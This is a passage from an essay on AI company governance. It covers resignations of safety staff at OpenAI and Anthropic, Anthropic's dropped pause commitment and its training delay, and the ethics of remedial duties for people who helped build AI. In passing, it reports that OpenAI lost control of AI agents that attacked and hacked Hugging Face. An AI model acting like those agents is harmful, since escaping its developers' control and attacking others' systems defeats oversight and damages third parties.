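Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He later told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety there had left. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both joined Anthropic.

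Those who left did achieve one clear change. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. It is much easier to credit Kokotajlo and the journalists with this than to credit Karnofsky with the charter, because OpenAI had used the agreements for years and dropped them within days of the publicity.

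But the people who left could no longer argue about OpenAI's decisions from inside, and those who stayed had fewer allies. Leike's move may have made Anthropic safer and OpenAI more dangerous.

### What Anthropic can show for its strategy

Anthropic's founders have had much more control over their company than Karnofsky had over OpenAI. Anthropic's favourable record therefore shows what safety-motivated people do when they are in charge, though they must still consider rivals and investors.

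Competitors adopted some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. As *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* recounts, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later produced their own frameworks, and many companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write something similar. This looks like the "race to the top" that Amodei hoped for, but Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because outside evaluators had helped to develop the idea and the British government was also asking companies for safety policies in 2023.

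Anthropic also publishes its alignment research, which other companies can use. It has supported laws requiring developers to be more open about risks, and export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei defends in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In September 2026 he promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and they have since started work. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence proposed similar steps for the whole industry. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, six AI companies had signed the accord by mid-October. They may have been following Anthropic's example, but may also have been responding to the government or to public alarm after that summer's break-ins.

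Anthropic probably sacrificed the most when it delayed its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay about the delay. He explains that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January so that it had time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He says that no accident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

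Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The larger group came from the teams that build Anthropic's models, where staff are hardest to spare, though it makes up only about 2% of the company's workforce.

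These are real changes, and someone who wanted Anthropic to slow down should welcome them. But we cannot tell how much its safety researchers influenced them. Employees of AI companies had published their open letter in July, Jacob Coxon had resigned in September, and members of Congress were asking about Anthropic's own security incidents. Amodei may have acted because of these events, or because of what he saw in Anthropic's models.

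Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. They may have thought a more careful company was worth more, or been reacting to rumours that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough in cryptography. One day's trading cannot show whether caution is good for business, but it suggests that the delay was not a great financial sacrifice.

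### From staying near the frontier to leading it

Anthropic was once much more reluctant to lead. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, it said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and started the commercial race. Holding Claude back may have delayed that race by several months, but it did not persuade OpenAI to wait.

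Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. By his account, it then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable and not merely acceptable. Zarkesh joined after the first of these changes, so he cannot have witnessed it.

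Amodei defends Anthropic's lead as a way to influence rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can still encourage better practices from second place.

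The amount of influence Anthropic gains by leading therefore matters a great deal. Suppose it could get rivals to adopt eight safety practices from second place and ten from first. The benefit of leading would be the two extra practices, which would have to be weighed against all the extra speed the lead caused in AI development. Nobody has published an estimate of the added influence or the added speed.

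### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its clearest promise to put safety before competition in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment in the policy's third version, published on 24 February 2026.

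In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It gave journalists blunter reasons. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

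This is a reasonable argument about strategy, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause alone is useful only if the company keeps it while others carry on. Anthropic could have promised from the start to pause only if its competitors did too.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Karnofsky led the work on the new version. He had spent months in 2023 trying to get companies to adopt such policies. He defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

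One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The employees were responding to complaints that Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Many denied that it had broken any such promise, but told the commenter to hold the company to the policy instead.

These employees may have been sincere. If so, they were vouching for a restraint that their company was free to remove, and it is troubling that people inside the company did not understand this. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, written by someone outside the company, had already warned that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and expressed doubt that Anthropic would in practice pause until its safeguards were good enough.

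Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some stopped believing any developer's safety promises. If Anthropic's example encouraged its rivals to make commitments, dropping one may have made it easier for them to drop theirs.

Karnofsky, who had worried about AI for years and had tried to restrain OpenAI from its board, concluded that the promise was a mistake, so this was not simply a case of executives overruling safety staff. He may have learned something at Anthropic that outsiders had missed. Critics will suspect that working there and being married to its president made the company's view more persuasive to him. Nine months later Anthropic did delay a training run, which suggests that a company can slow down without having promised to. But outsiders could not have required that delay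 and cannot require future ones.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, California time. At both companies he had worked on making models more capable, through pretraining research, and not on safety. He accused the companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and suggested that preventing this might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

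Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. According to paddo, other reports put his arrival in July, which would make it about two months. Either way, he spent most of his three years at OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners later. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia at the company about OpenAI and China. His testimony is therefore mainly about the company's outlook and incentives, not a particular act of misconduct.

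By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. paddo thinks this was largely because senior people still at the companies agreed with Coxon. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed his account of what AI researchers fear, and Marks and Joe Benton called it broadly accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was a time for "extreme caution". It also helped that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post.

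Hubinger and Marks could make Coxon's warning more credible because they had stayed. Readers might have dismissed a young researcher with a few months at Anthropic, but the head of its alignment research was harder to dismiss. This is one of the better arguments for keeping worried people inside developers. But Hubinger had held the same view before Coxon resigned, and the public paid much more attention to it afterwards. Hubinger and Coxon seem to have achieved more together than either would have alone.

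The effect of their warning is less clear. Huamani reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but paddo says Sanders was already drafting one. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the posts "scary as hell".

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress and promising to let outside evaluators in. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Amodei gave two other reasons for the essay, the growing speed of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, and he probably did not write such a detailed plan in four days. He also ruled out Coxon's suggestion, writing that slowing down did not mean halting training. Coxon may have hastened the essay or made it bolder, but we have no good evidence that he caused it.

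### Zarkesh and the case for staying ahead

Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He first researched how to train AI to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for Anthropic's researchers. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

He does not accuse his former colleagues of greed or bad faith. He thinks that Anthropic selects altruistic people, that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and that the company deserves a lot of credit for delaying its model and moving researchers to safety. His worry is about where their altruism leads:

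1. Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to use AI well.
2. So it seems better for everyone if Anthropic stays ahead.
3. So a safety measure that would let a rival overtake can seem harmful, even to people who care about safety.

Zarkesh says he was gradually disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. Besides the promise to pause, he mentions "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store business customers' data. Stored data can help a company find people misusing its models. Anthropic had planned to end the arrangement but decided to keep offering it.

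The reasoning also gives Anthropic's staff a motive to think badly of competitors. If OpenAI turned out to be just as responsible, the altruistic case for racing against it would disappear. Zarkesh thinks this motive has made Anthropic too hostile to OpenAI and China, making cooperation harder. He praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which developers could use to agree on a pace. He fears that Anthropic would find respectable reasons to reject almost any such agreement that would make it lose its lead.

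According to a Chinese report by IT Home (2026), he once described the company's culture as a "hive mind", and he ends by urging his former colleagues to talk to other people in the industry. He also criticises Amodei for giving OpenAI's figures only one sentence in his essay, and says it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. If he is right, the distrust that makes Anthropic want to lead also weakens the influence meant to justify its lead.

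Chivers (2026) also reports, in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, that Coxon had described a similar pattern. But Zarkesh wrote more than two months after Coxon's posts had reached most people in the industry, so we should not treat the two accounts as fully independent.

Anthropic's staff may be biased against OpenAI, but that does not make their low opinion of it wrong. OpenAI did fail to give its alignment team the promised computing power, and it lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Zarkesh's argument is a reason for staff to check that opinion rather than abandon it. They could decide in advance what a trustworthy rival would do, and see whether they still find fault when OpenAI does it.

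### Can people who profit or leave judge fairly?

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which might gain if people lost faith in Anthropic, but he was at least as critical of OpenAI.

Giving up shares is good evidence that a person is sincere, but neither giving them up nor keeping them shows whether someone is right. Still, money probably has some effect on what people believe. Caution does not always cost staff money. When Anthropic's shares rose by 7% after the delay was announced, an employee who held $2 million in shares gained about $140,000 on paper. But a long pause that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers would probably cost staff money.

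Zarkesh says more about pride than about money. He found it deeply unsettling to think that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse. Someone who gave away all her shares could find that thought just as unsettling, and perhaps more so if she had joined to do good. Paying safety staff in cash would therefore remove only part of the bias.

He also admits that he did not appreciate how far his own reasoning was motivated until he had left. His account is useful for understanding how an intelligent and well-meaning employee who wants to think that his work does good can overlook such a bias, though he knows much less about what his colleagues were thinking. He may also have acquired a new bias, because people who resign want to think that they had to. After leaving, he spent three months talking to people at other developers, AI safety researchers and journalists, and he became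 more convinced that he had been right to go.

### What would the companies have done without them?

In CFR's interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described the separate histories of Anthropic and OpenAI as a "side-by-side experiment". People worried about AI risk founded and run Anthropic, while those at OpenAI lost much of their power. If Anthropic has behaved better, the influence of such people may be the reason.

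In a proper experiment, what happens to one group should not affect the other, but OpenAI and Anthropic have affected each other. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Leike and others later joined them, so OpenAI may have become less careful partly because Anthropic existed. The companies also compete for customers and staff, and each has sped up in response to the other. To know what the founders achieved by leaving, we would need to know how OpenAI would have behaved if they had stayed, and how the industry would have behaved with one fewer leading developer.

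The witnesses are not a fair sample either. Coxon and Zarkesh are two of the few people to leave Anthropic and criticise it publicly, while most of its 5,300 employees have said nothing. Some of those employees may have won important arguments that the company keeps confidential, and others may have lost arguments and stayed. People who think their influence is working have more reason to stay than people who think it has failed, so both those who stay and those who leave can honestly report that their experience supports their choice. Almost all the evidence also comes from two companies.

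Outsiders could learn more if developers recorded every time safety staff asked for a delay, a restriction or more resources, what managers decided, and why. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check such a record and publish the totals without revealing trade secrets. If safety staff had asked for 40 delays and were granted two, a new recruit would know roughly how much influence to expect. She would not know whether the company would have made those two delays anyway, but she could ask the evaluators whether managers had been planning them before staff asked.

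## Does having helped create a danger change what one owes?

This morning a woman put a lethal poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. He will die unless she warns him. Almost everybody would say she must warn him, but philosophers disagree about what she does if she stays silent. Their answers matter for anyone who has already helped an AI developer and could still reduce the danger.

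According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna points out in discussing this case that if the man dies, she will have killed him by poisoning the tea, not by staying silent. By staying silent, she only fails to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, or allows herself to have killed.

Hanna tests this with two choices. Suppose the poisoner can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. Someone choosing only between letting one person die and letting five die should save the five, but it seems the poisoner must warn her victim. So her silence is worse than ordinarily letting someone die. Now suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving down a mountain path where an innocent person lies unconscious. If silence were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing one and killing five, and she should drive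 over him. It seems she may not, so her silence is less serious than killing.

These views differ on how much she must sacrifice. Suppose her phone is dead and she can warn the man only by crossing a slope where rocks are falling. If silence is like killing him, she must cross even if she will almost certainly die. If it is like ordinary allowing, she need not risk more than a neighbour who happened to see the poison, which is hard to believe. On a view between the two, she must take serious risks that the neighbour could refuse to take, but need not necessarily accept certain death.

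Unruh defends a view of this kind in *Letting Climate Change*. She treats the silence as a non-standard case of allowing harm, and adds that people have extra reason to care about what their own actions lead to. She thinks such cases are common. For example, people whose past emissions will harm future generations can still act to limit the damage.

Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone has this extra reason. He asks why a person should care especially about her own violations of people's rights, rather than about everyone's in proportion to their seriousness, and he finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in the idea. Samuel Scheffler's work suggests a reply: anyone who holds herself to moral standards has to take special responsibility for what she does, because she uses those standards to regulate her own conduct. The man about to drink the tea may not mind who rings him. But if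 ringing him is burdensome, he and the neighbour can both fairly say that the poisoner should bear the burden.

### From a teapot to an AI developer

Someone who funded or worked for a developer differs from the poisoner in several ways that might weaken her duty. First, AI may never cause a catastrophe. Suppose the tea has only a one in ten chance of killing the man. The woman must still warn him, because if he dies she will have killed him, and by then a warning will be useless. But the lower chance reduces what she must sacrifice, so she should leave work to find him but perhaps not cross the rockfall. With AI the chance may be much smaller, but the possible harm is vastly greater. Someone who raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million would have added 8,000 expected deaths. She could not compensate anyone after extinction, so her remedial duty would have to be almost entirely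 a duty to prevent it.

A developer also makes its own decisions. Suppose the man will drink the tea only if a waiter who knows about the poison chooses to serve it. Bazargan-Forward argues in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016) that someone who wrongly enables another person's wrongdoing can still owe prevention or compensation. He imagines a man who discards his gun collection by throwing it from his car in a high-crime part of town. A criminal uses one of the guns to commit a murder. If we could have prevented the murder only by imposing a burden on someone other than the criminal, we could justifiably have imposed a much larger one on the man in the car than on a passer-by.

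Bazargan-Forward thinks that, other things being equal, the person who does the harm owes more than the enabler. Suppose a careless employee leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks somebody's property. The vandal wrongs the owner and also the employee, who becomes accountable for damage he never wanted. If Anthropic is wrongly racing, Dustin Moskovitz could make a similar complaint, since he says he invested for the sake of safety. The complaint would not cancel whatever he owes the public. A donor who had ignored obvious warnings could hardly make that complaint, just as the man who threw away his guns could hardly complain about the murderer.

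Bazargan-Forward considers only cases in which the harm would not have happened without the contribution. If Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere in 2017, this argument does not apply to Open Philanthropy's grant. A critic would need a view such as John Gardner's, on which help can matter morally even if someone else would have provided it.

Many contributors acted in good faith. Suppose the woman mistook the poison for sugar and discovers her mistake at noon. Nobody can blame her for what she did that morning, but she will be to blame if she now keeps quiet. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, the political philosopher David Miller (2008) describes a polluter who has no reason to think the waste he pours into a river is harmful. Miller thinks that if people later discover lasting damage, the polluter has to clean it up or compensate those affected. He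 allows exceptions if the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or if the process that produced the waste also brought large benefits to the wider community.

An early donor to OpenAI could appeal to both exceptions, because thousands of decisions separate a grant in 2017 from a model in 2026, and AI may bring better medicine for everyone. The appeal to benefits is much weaker if the danger is extinction, because no one would survive to enjoy them. *Reparative Justice* (2018) is somewhat stricter about who must bear the burdens of wrongful harm. It would shift them from victims to those who caused the harm or were complicit in it, which requires less fault than punishment does, but still some.

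The Americans surveyed by Christian Barry and his colleagues were also lenient towards people who unknowingly removed a barrier to harm, but the researchers asked about paying compensation, not about warning the victim while the harm could still be prevented. An innocent contributor has a stronger duty to prevent harm than to pay for it afterwards, since a warning may take her little effort and spare the victim the harm altogether.

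Innocent and culpable contributors differ mainly in how much they must give up to reduce the danger. If a woman poisons a man's drink because she mistook the poison for sugar, both are unlucky, and it would be harsh to make her ruin her life to spare him a small risk. If she meant to poison him, she could have avoided the whole problem, so she has little ground to complain if fixing it ruins her. By the same reasoning, a donor who made a reasonable mistake in 2017 should share what she knows and give some time or money to reducing the danger. Someone who knowingly helped a reckless developer might have to give up her career or most of her wealth.

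Thousands of people have contributed to AI developers, often years apart. Miller imagines ten travellers who load their bags onto one camel, which collapses when the ninth person adds theirs. He holds all ten equally responsible, because they could predict what would happen and chance decided the order in which they loaded their bags. He thinks early emitters of greenhouse gases are different, because they knew little about climate change, their emissions alone would have done limited damage, and later generations could have cut back.

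The philosopher Joseph Chan disagrees, using an example of two groups who cross a ravine on a fallen tree. One group has used it for trade for years, while the other has crossed only for medical help. When the second group starts trading too, the trunk turns out to be too weak, and Chan thinks the first group should pay most of the cost of a new bridge. Miller replies that this assumes every crossing weakened the trunk. If the trunk would have lasted indefinitely under its original use, Miller thinks the groups should share the cost, perhaps according to how much each will benefit.

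OpenAI's first donors can compare themselves to early emitters of greenhouse gases, since a small nonprofit laboratory was not dangerous on its own and later investors did not have to fund a race. The comparison fits the people who funded Anthropic in 2021 less well, because they knew what Anthropic planned to build and so could expect others to add to the danger.

People who helped create a danger cannot always split the duty to prevent harm the way they could split the cost of replacing something. If a thousand people each put a drop of poison in a man's teapot and only one of them still has his phone number, she has to call and warn him.

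### Who is in a position to put it right?

Miller's more general theory takes this into account. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, explains that Miller starts from people in a situation that is morally unacceptable, and then asks who has the relevant connections to them. Miller developed the theory for nations, but one can ask the same questions about individuals and companies. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, distinguishes several kinds of connection:

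- A person may have contributed to the situation in a purely causal way.
- She may be responsible for the outcome of her own choices, even if she did nothing blameworthy.
- She may be to blame for it.
- She may be especially able to help.
- She may benefit from the situation.
- She may belong to a community with the people who need help.

Miller gives none of these connections automatic priority, and writes that "there is no algorithm" for settling disputes between them. We have to rely on our intuitions about how much each one matters.

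A former OpenAI engineer with modest savings may have a strong causal connection to AI risk but little money to address it, though she may know things about the company that nobody outside it knows. Moskovitz's causal connection through the 2017 grant is disputed, and he has given up any personal profit from Anthropic, but he can afford to fund hundreds of researchers. Microsoft invested far more in OpenAI than Open Philanthropy gave, expected to profit, and has enormous resources. Under Miller's theory, Microsoft should probably do more than either of them, and safety-motivated people are not the obvious people to turn to first for a remedy.

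This flexibility has a drawback. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory could let states that caused a problem, and are to blame for it, avoid having to remedy it. A developer could similarly say that governments are better able to make AI safe, which might be true but would be a poor reason for the developer to do nothing. We can avoid this by separating who should act first from who should ultimately pay. If the poisoner cannot ring the man, the neighbour should, and the poisoner should cover the expense.

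Brooks also argues that Miller should not confine shared responsibility to nations, because members of a church or a profession can share an identity and a common project too. This is a weak ground for demanding much from effective altruists who had no involvement with OpenAI, even if it implies that they share responsibility for what the movement's largest funder did. Members of a loose movement have much less control over it than voters have over their nation. Many people who call themselves effective altruists had no say in the grant, and some opposed it.

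### What about people who profited?

Some people gain from AI without having helped to build it, such as someone who inherits Anthropic shares. Barry and Wiens ask in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* when an innocent gain like this creates a duty to the victims. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft, she has to return it. But if two people take refuge in a café after a terrorist bombing, meet by chance and start a lucrative business, they have no special duty to the bomb's victims.

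For Barry and Wiens, the difference depends on whether keeping the benefit sustains a wrongful harm. If Susan keeps the car, John goes without it, but closing the business would not help anyone the bomb injured. A benefit can also sustain a wrongful harm if an institution provides it by violating someone's claims. In a law firm that holds women back, the men who are promoted may owe something to the women, even if nobody can say which woman should have had which job.

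Nobody owns Anthropic's profits the way John owns his car. But if people have a claim not to face the risks that Anthropic imposes, and its shares are valuable because it takes those risks, the heir is in much the same position as the men at the law firm. If a more careful Anthropic would be worth just as much, her gain is closer to the chance meeting in the café. The company's shares rose when it announced it was delaying its next model, which is slight evidence that some of their value does not depend on speed.

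Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* that people who benefit involuntarily from injustice have a duty to its victims. Unterreiner retells one of his examples in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*. Four islanders live off their own crops. One secretly tries to divert an underground river to her land, but she bungles the work and later kills herself. The diversion destroys a second islander's whole crop, and he needs 200 kilos to survive. It also sends extra water to a third, who harvests 400 kilos instead of her usual 200. The fourth grows 700 kilos by working much harder than the others. Butt thinks the third islander should supply the 200 kilos, although the fourth could spare more. Applied to AI, this would mean asking the heir to pay before asking someone who had become equally rich by selling furniture.

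Early investors and employees contributed to the developer, so they are not just lucky heirs, but their profits still affect how much they can reasonably refuse to pay. Barry and Wiens accept that Susan may have a defence if she has innocently built her life around the car and returning its value would leave her worse off than if she had never received it. She loses this defence if she suspected where the car came from. An engineer who thinks her employer is wrongly endangering everyone therefore cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that she has spent the money from her shares on an expensive house.

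Unterreiner discusses Avia Pasternak's view that people who choose to profit from an injustice can owe its victims more than they gained, since they could have refused the benefit. By that standard, an employee who made $1 million from shares in a developer she knew to be acting wrongly might have to pay more than that. Unterreiner objects that this would also condemn people who fight an injustice and profit from it. In the film *Thank You for Smoking*, a tobacco lobbyist accuses an anti-smoking campaigner of wanting a sick teenager to die because the death would increase the campaigner's budget. Unterreiner thinks the campaigner may keep his benefits unless he is using the injustice mainly to enrich himself.

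AI safety charities whose donations rise whenever AI becomes more frightening are in the campaigner's position. An investor who buys a developer's shares to influence it and gives away the profit may be too. Joe Carlsmith had both charitable and personal reasons for accepting Anthropic shares, so on Unterreiner's account it would matter which were his main reasons. This test is more lenient than Pasternak's toward safety-motivated shareholders, but it is also easier for people to pass by deceiving themselves about their motives.

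It is not obvious who should receive the money. Goodin and Barry point out in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* that the problem is fairly simple if the beneficiary can return what she received to its owner, but otherwise she has to work out how much to give up and to whom. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* contrasts paying for the particular harm that produced the gain with returning the gain to society's general pool of resources. Anthropic's founders could satisfy the second requirement by giving their 80% to hospitals, but they would have to spend at least some of it on protecting people from AI to satisfy the first.

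### How could a contributor put things right?

If a poisoner stops adding poison and goes home, the man she poisoned is still in danger. Resigning from an AI developer is similar. If Carlsmith left Anthropic because he had come to see his job there as a mistake, he would still have to consider what he could do for anyone his work had made less safe.

The closest equivalent to the poisoner's phone call is to tell people something new that they can act on. Evidence that a company has denied its safety team the computing power it promised is much more useful than another general warning about extinction, which adds little now that developers publish such warnings themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise OpenAI, which is about as much as anyone could ask of an employee who had acted in good faith.

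Someone who vouched for a developer should also withdraw the endorsement and try to reach the people who relied on it. 80,000 Hours protected future readers when it stopped listing most jobs at OpenAI, but it could have done more for past readers by writing to those who had already applied.

A past contributor can also try to restrain the developer. The danger a developer poses depends on what it does next, so supporting laws or agreements that restrain it may prevent more harm than anything the contributor could do about the original contribution. Jaan Tallinn now calls for a moratorium on training new models, and Moskovitz is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits. Either could be fulfilling a duty to remedy his contribution, whether or not he thinks he has one. But Tallinn justifies the moratorium by the danger of AI, not by his own part in financing Anthropic, and Moskovitz still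 defends the OpenAI grant.

Holden Karnofsky came closer to rejecting such a duty when he defended the grant in 2023, though he admitted he did not know whether it had done more harm than good. A contributor that unsure has some reason to take precautions, just as someone who may have left the gas on should go home and check.

Could someone who contributed to AI risk make up for it by doing good elsewhere? In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu argues that wrongdoers have two duties, one to compensate the victim and another to restore the value they have removed from the world. If Jones breaks Smith's finger, he has to pay Smith's medical bills. If he kills Smith, he cannot compensate him, but he still has to do as much good for others as the harm he did. Without this second duty, it might seem that Jones would owe less for killing Smith than for breaking his finger.

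Karhu admits that this may seem to let a rich murderer off cheaply, since a few thousand pounds can save a life in a very poor country. But he denies that good done elsewhere can replace compensation that is still possible. It would be odd if such good could replace a warning that is still possible. The poisoner cannot donate to a malaria charity instead of warning the man about the tea. So while people can still reduce the danger from AI, a contributor with a remedial duty cannot discharge it just by donating to an unrelated cause, though other duties might sometimes outweigh it.

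She may not have to reduce the exact danger she helped create. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, discusses the difficulties of offsetting risks one has imposed. If the woman poisons one man's tea and then saves a different man from poisoning, the first man still has a complaint. Extinction is unusual because it threatens everyone, so someone who helped OpenAI build more dangerous models could protect the same people by making Google DeepMind's models safer. But a company that OpenAI's agents had already hacked would still be owed repairs or an apology.

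A researcher who helped create the danger can also make amends by staying at a developer to reduce it, even if the developer pays her to do so. Karhu imagines that Jones makes amends by volunteering abroad and ends up enjoying it. Karhu thinks Jones has still done his duty, because the point is to do good, not to suffer. Persson's complaint about self-indulgence also applies to someone who resigns only to avoid complicity, if the danger grows because she left.

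An employee who stays at an AI developer to work on safety may keep adding to what she owes. Suppose that an engineer's past work created three units of danger. In a safety job at the same company, she removes two units a year but adds one by helping the company sell more powerful models, so she needs three years to offset the danger she created. If she could remove one and a half units a year at an independent evaluator without adding any, she would need only two years. Nobody can measure danger this precisely, but she can compare the two jobs instead of assuming that all safety work inside the company reduces what she owes.

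She should also consider whether she would still be free to warn people. Evan Hubinger has spoken publicly about extinction while staying at Anthropic. But Carlsmith needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, so he might find it harder than an outsider to pass on a warning that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

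## Should past contributors put AI risk ahead of other causes?

Money that a past contributor spends on reducing AI risk can't go to other causes, such as malaria nets. Suppose Nadia used to improve models at an AI developer, while Leo has always sold furniture. Each has $1 million to give away, and they agree on every fact. They expect $1 million to save 200 lives if spent on health aid in poor countries, or 150 lives on average if spent on reducing AI risk. Leo should choose health aid, but Nadia may have an extra reason to spend hers on AI risk, because she helped create it.

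The figure for health aid is realistic. Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* cites an estimate that the charity Malaria Consortium saves a life for every $3,000 to $5,000 it receives. The figure for AI is invented, because nobody knows how much safety $1 million buys.

### How much more should her own harm count?

Let *w* be the weight that Nadia should give to averting harm she contributed to. If *w* is 10, preventing one such death counts as much as preventing ten others. Let *s* be the share of the averted harm that is traceable to her. That share counts *w* times and the rest counts once, so AI comes first for her when

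150 × (1 + (*w* − 1)*s*) > 200

If *w* is 10, *s* must exceed about 3.7%. Nobody can derive the right weight, but 10 is not absurd. Most people think the woman who poisoned the tea must warn her one victim even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, which implies a weight above five.

The table gives the value of the AI option for different weights and shares. AI comes first wherever the number is above 200.

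| Nadia's share of the harm | *w* = 2 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150 | 151 | 165 |
| 5% | 158 | 218 | 893 |
| 100% | 300 | 1,500 | 15,000 |

To change Nadia's ranking, the weight on her own harm would have to exceed 334 if her share of the harm is 0.1%, but only one and a third if her share is 100%. So two philosophers who agree that she should count her own harm ten times could still disagree about where she should send the money, because they disagree about how much of the harm is hers.

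### How much of the danger is hers?

Suppose Anthropic is responsible for a third of the danger from AI. If its 5,300 staff split this equally, each has a share of about 0.006%, and their past gives them almost no reason to rank causes differently from Leo. If the seven founders split it instead, each has almost 5%, and AI comes first for them. Nadia's share might be zero if her employer could have replaced her with someone just as good and responsibility depends only on the difference she made. But on a view like Christopher Kutz's, she may be accountable for everything the group did. Her share would then be 100%, and AI would rank far ahead of other causes for her.

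Christian Barry defends a position between these extremes in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*. He imagines a great many people who each dump a little waste in a river because it is slightly easier than taking it to the town dump. Together they harm a woman downstream. It would be fairest if they all shared the cost of compensating her. But if the others cannot be made to pay, Barry doubts that one polluter, Susan, owes only a tiny fraction of it. He thinks she would owe compensation even if she had dumped her waste to save her job.

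On this view, Nadia's share can grow when her former colleagues do nothing. If 1,000 people are equally responsible for a danger and only 20 will help to reduce it, each of the 20 might have to provide 5% of the remedy instead of 0.1%. That is hard on them, but they can complain to the other 980, and the people in danger have done nothing to deserve a smaller remedy.

Nadia probably doesn't know her share. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry, 2005) considers people who are unsure whether, or how much, they contributed to a problem, and notes that courts deal with such doubts by setting a burden and a standard of proof. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 40% chance that her share is 10% and a 60% chance that it is nothing. Her average share is 4%, so AI comes first if she goes by averages. If she instead used the civil court standard of "more likely than not", she would count as not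 having contributed and would give to health aid. Averages seem better suited to her decision, because courts set their standards partly to avoid forcing innocent people to pay, and Nadia is giving voluntarily.

### A debt to pay first

If Nadia gave extra weight to harm she helped cause, she would, oddly, have to give either everything to AI risk or nothing. A small change in her estimate of her share of the harm could move the whole $1 million. Her past would also affect every later gift, however much she had already done.

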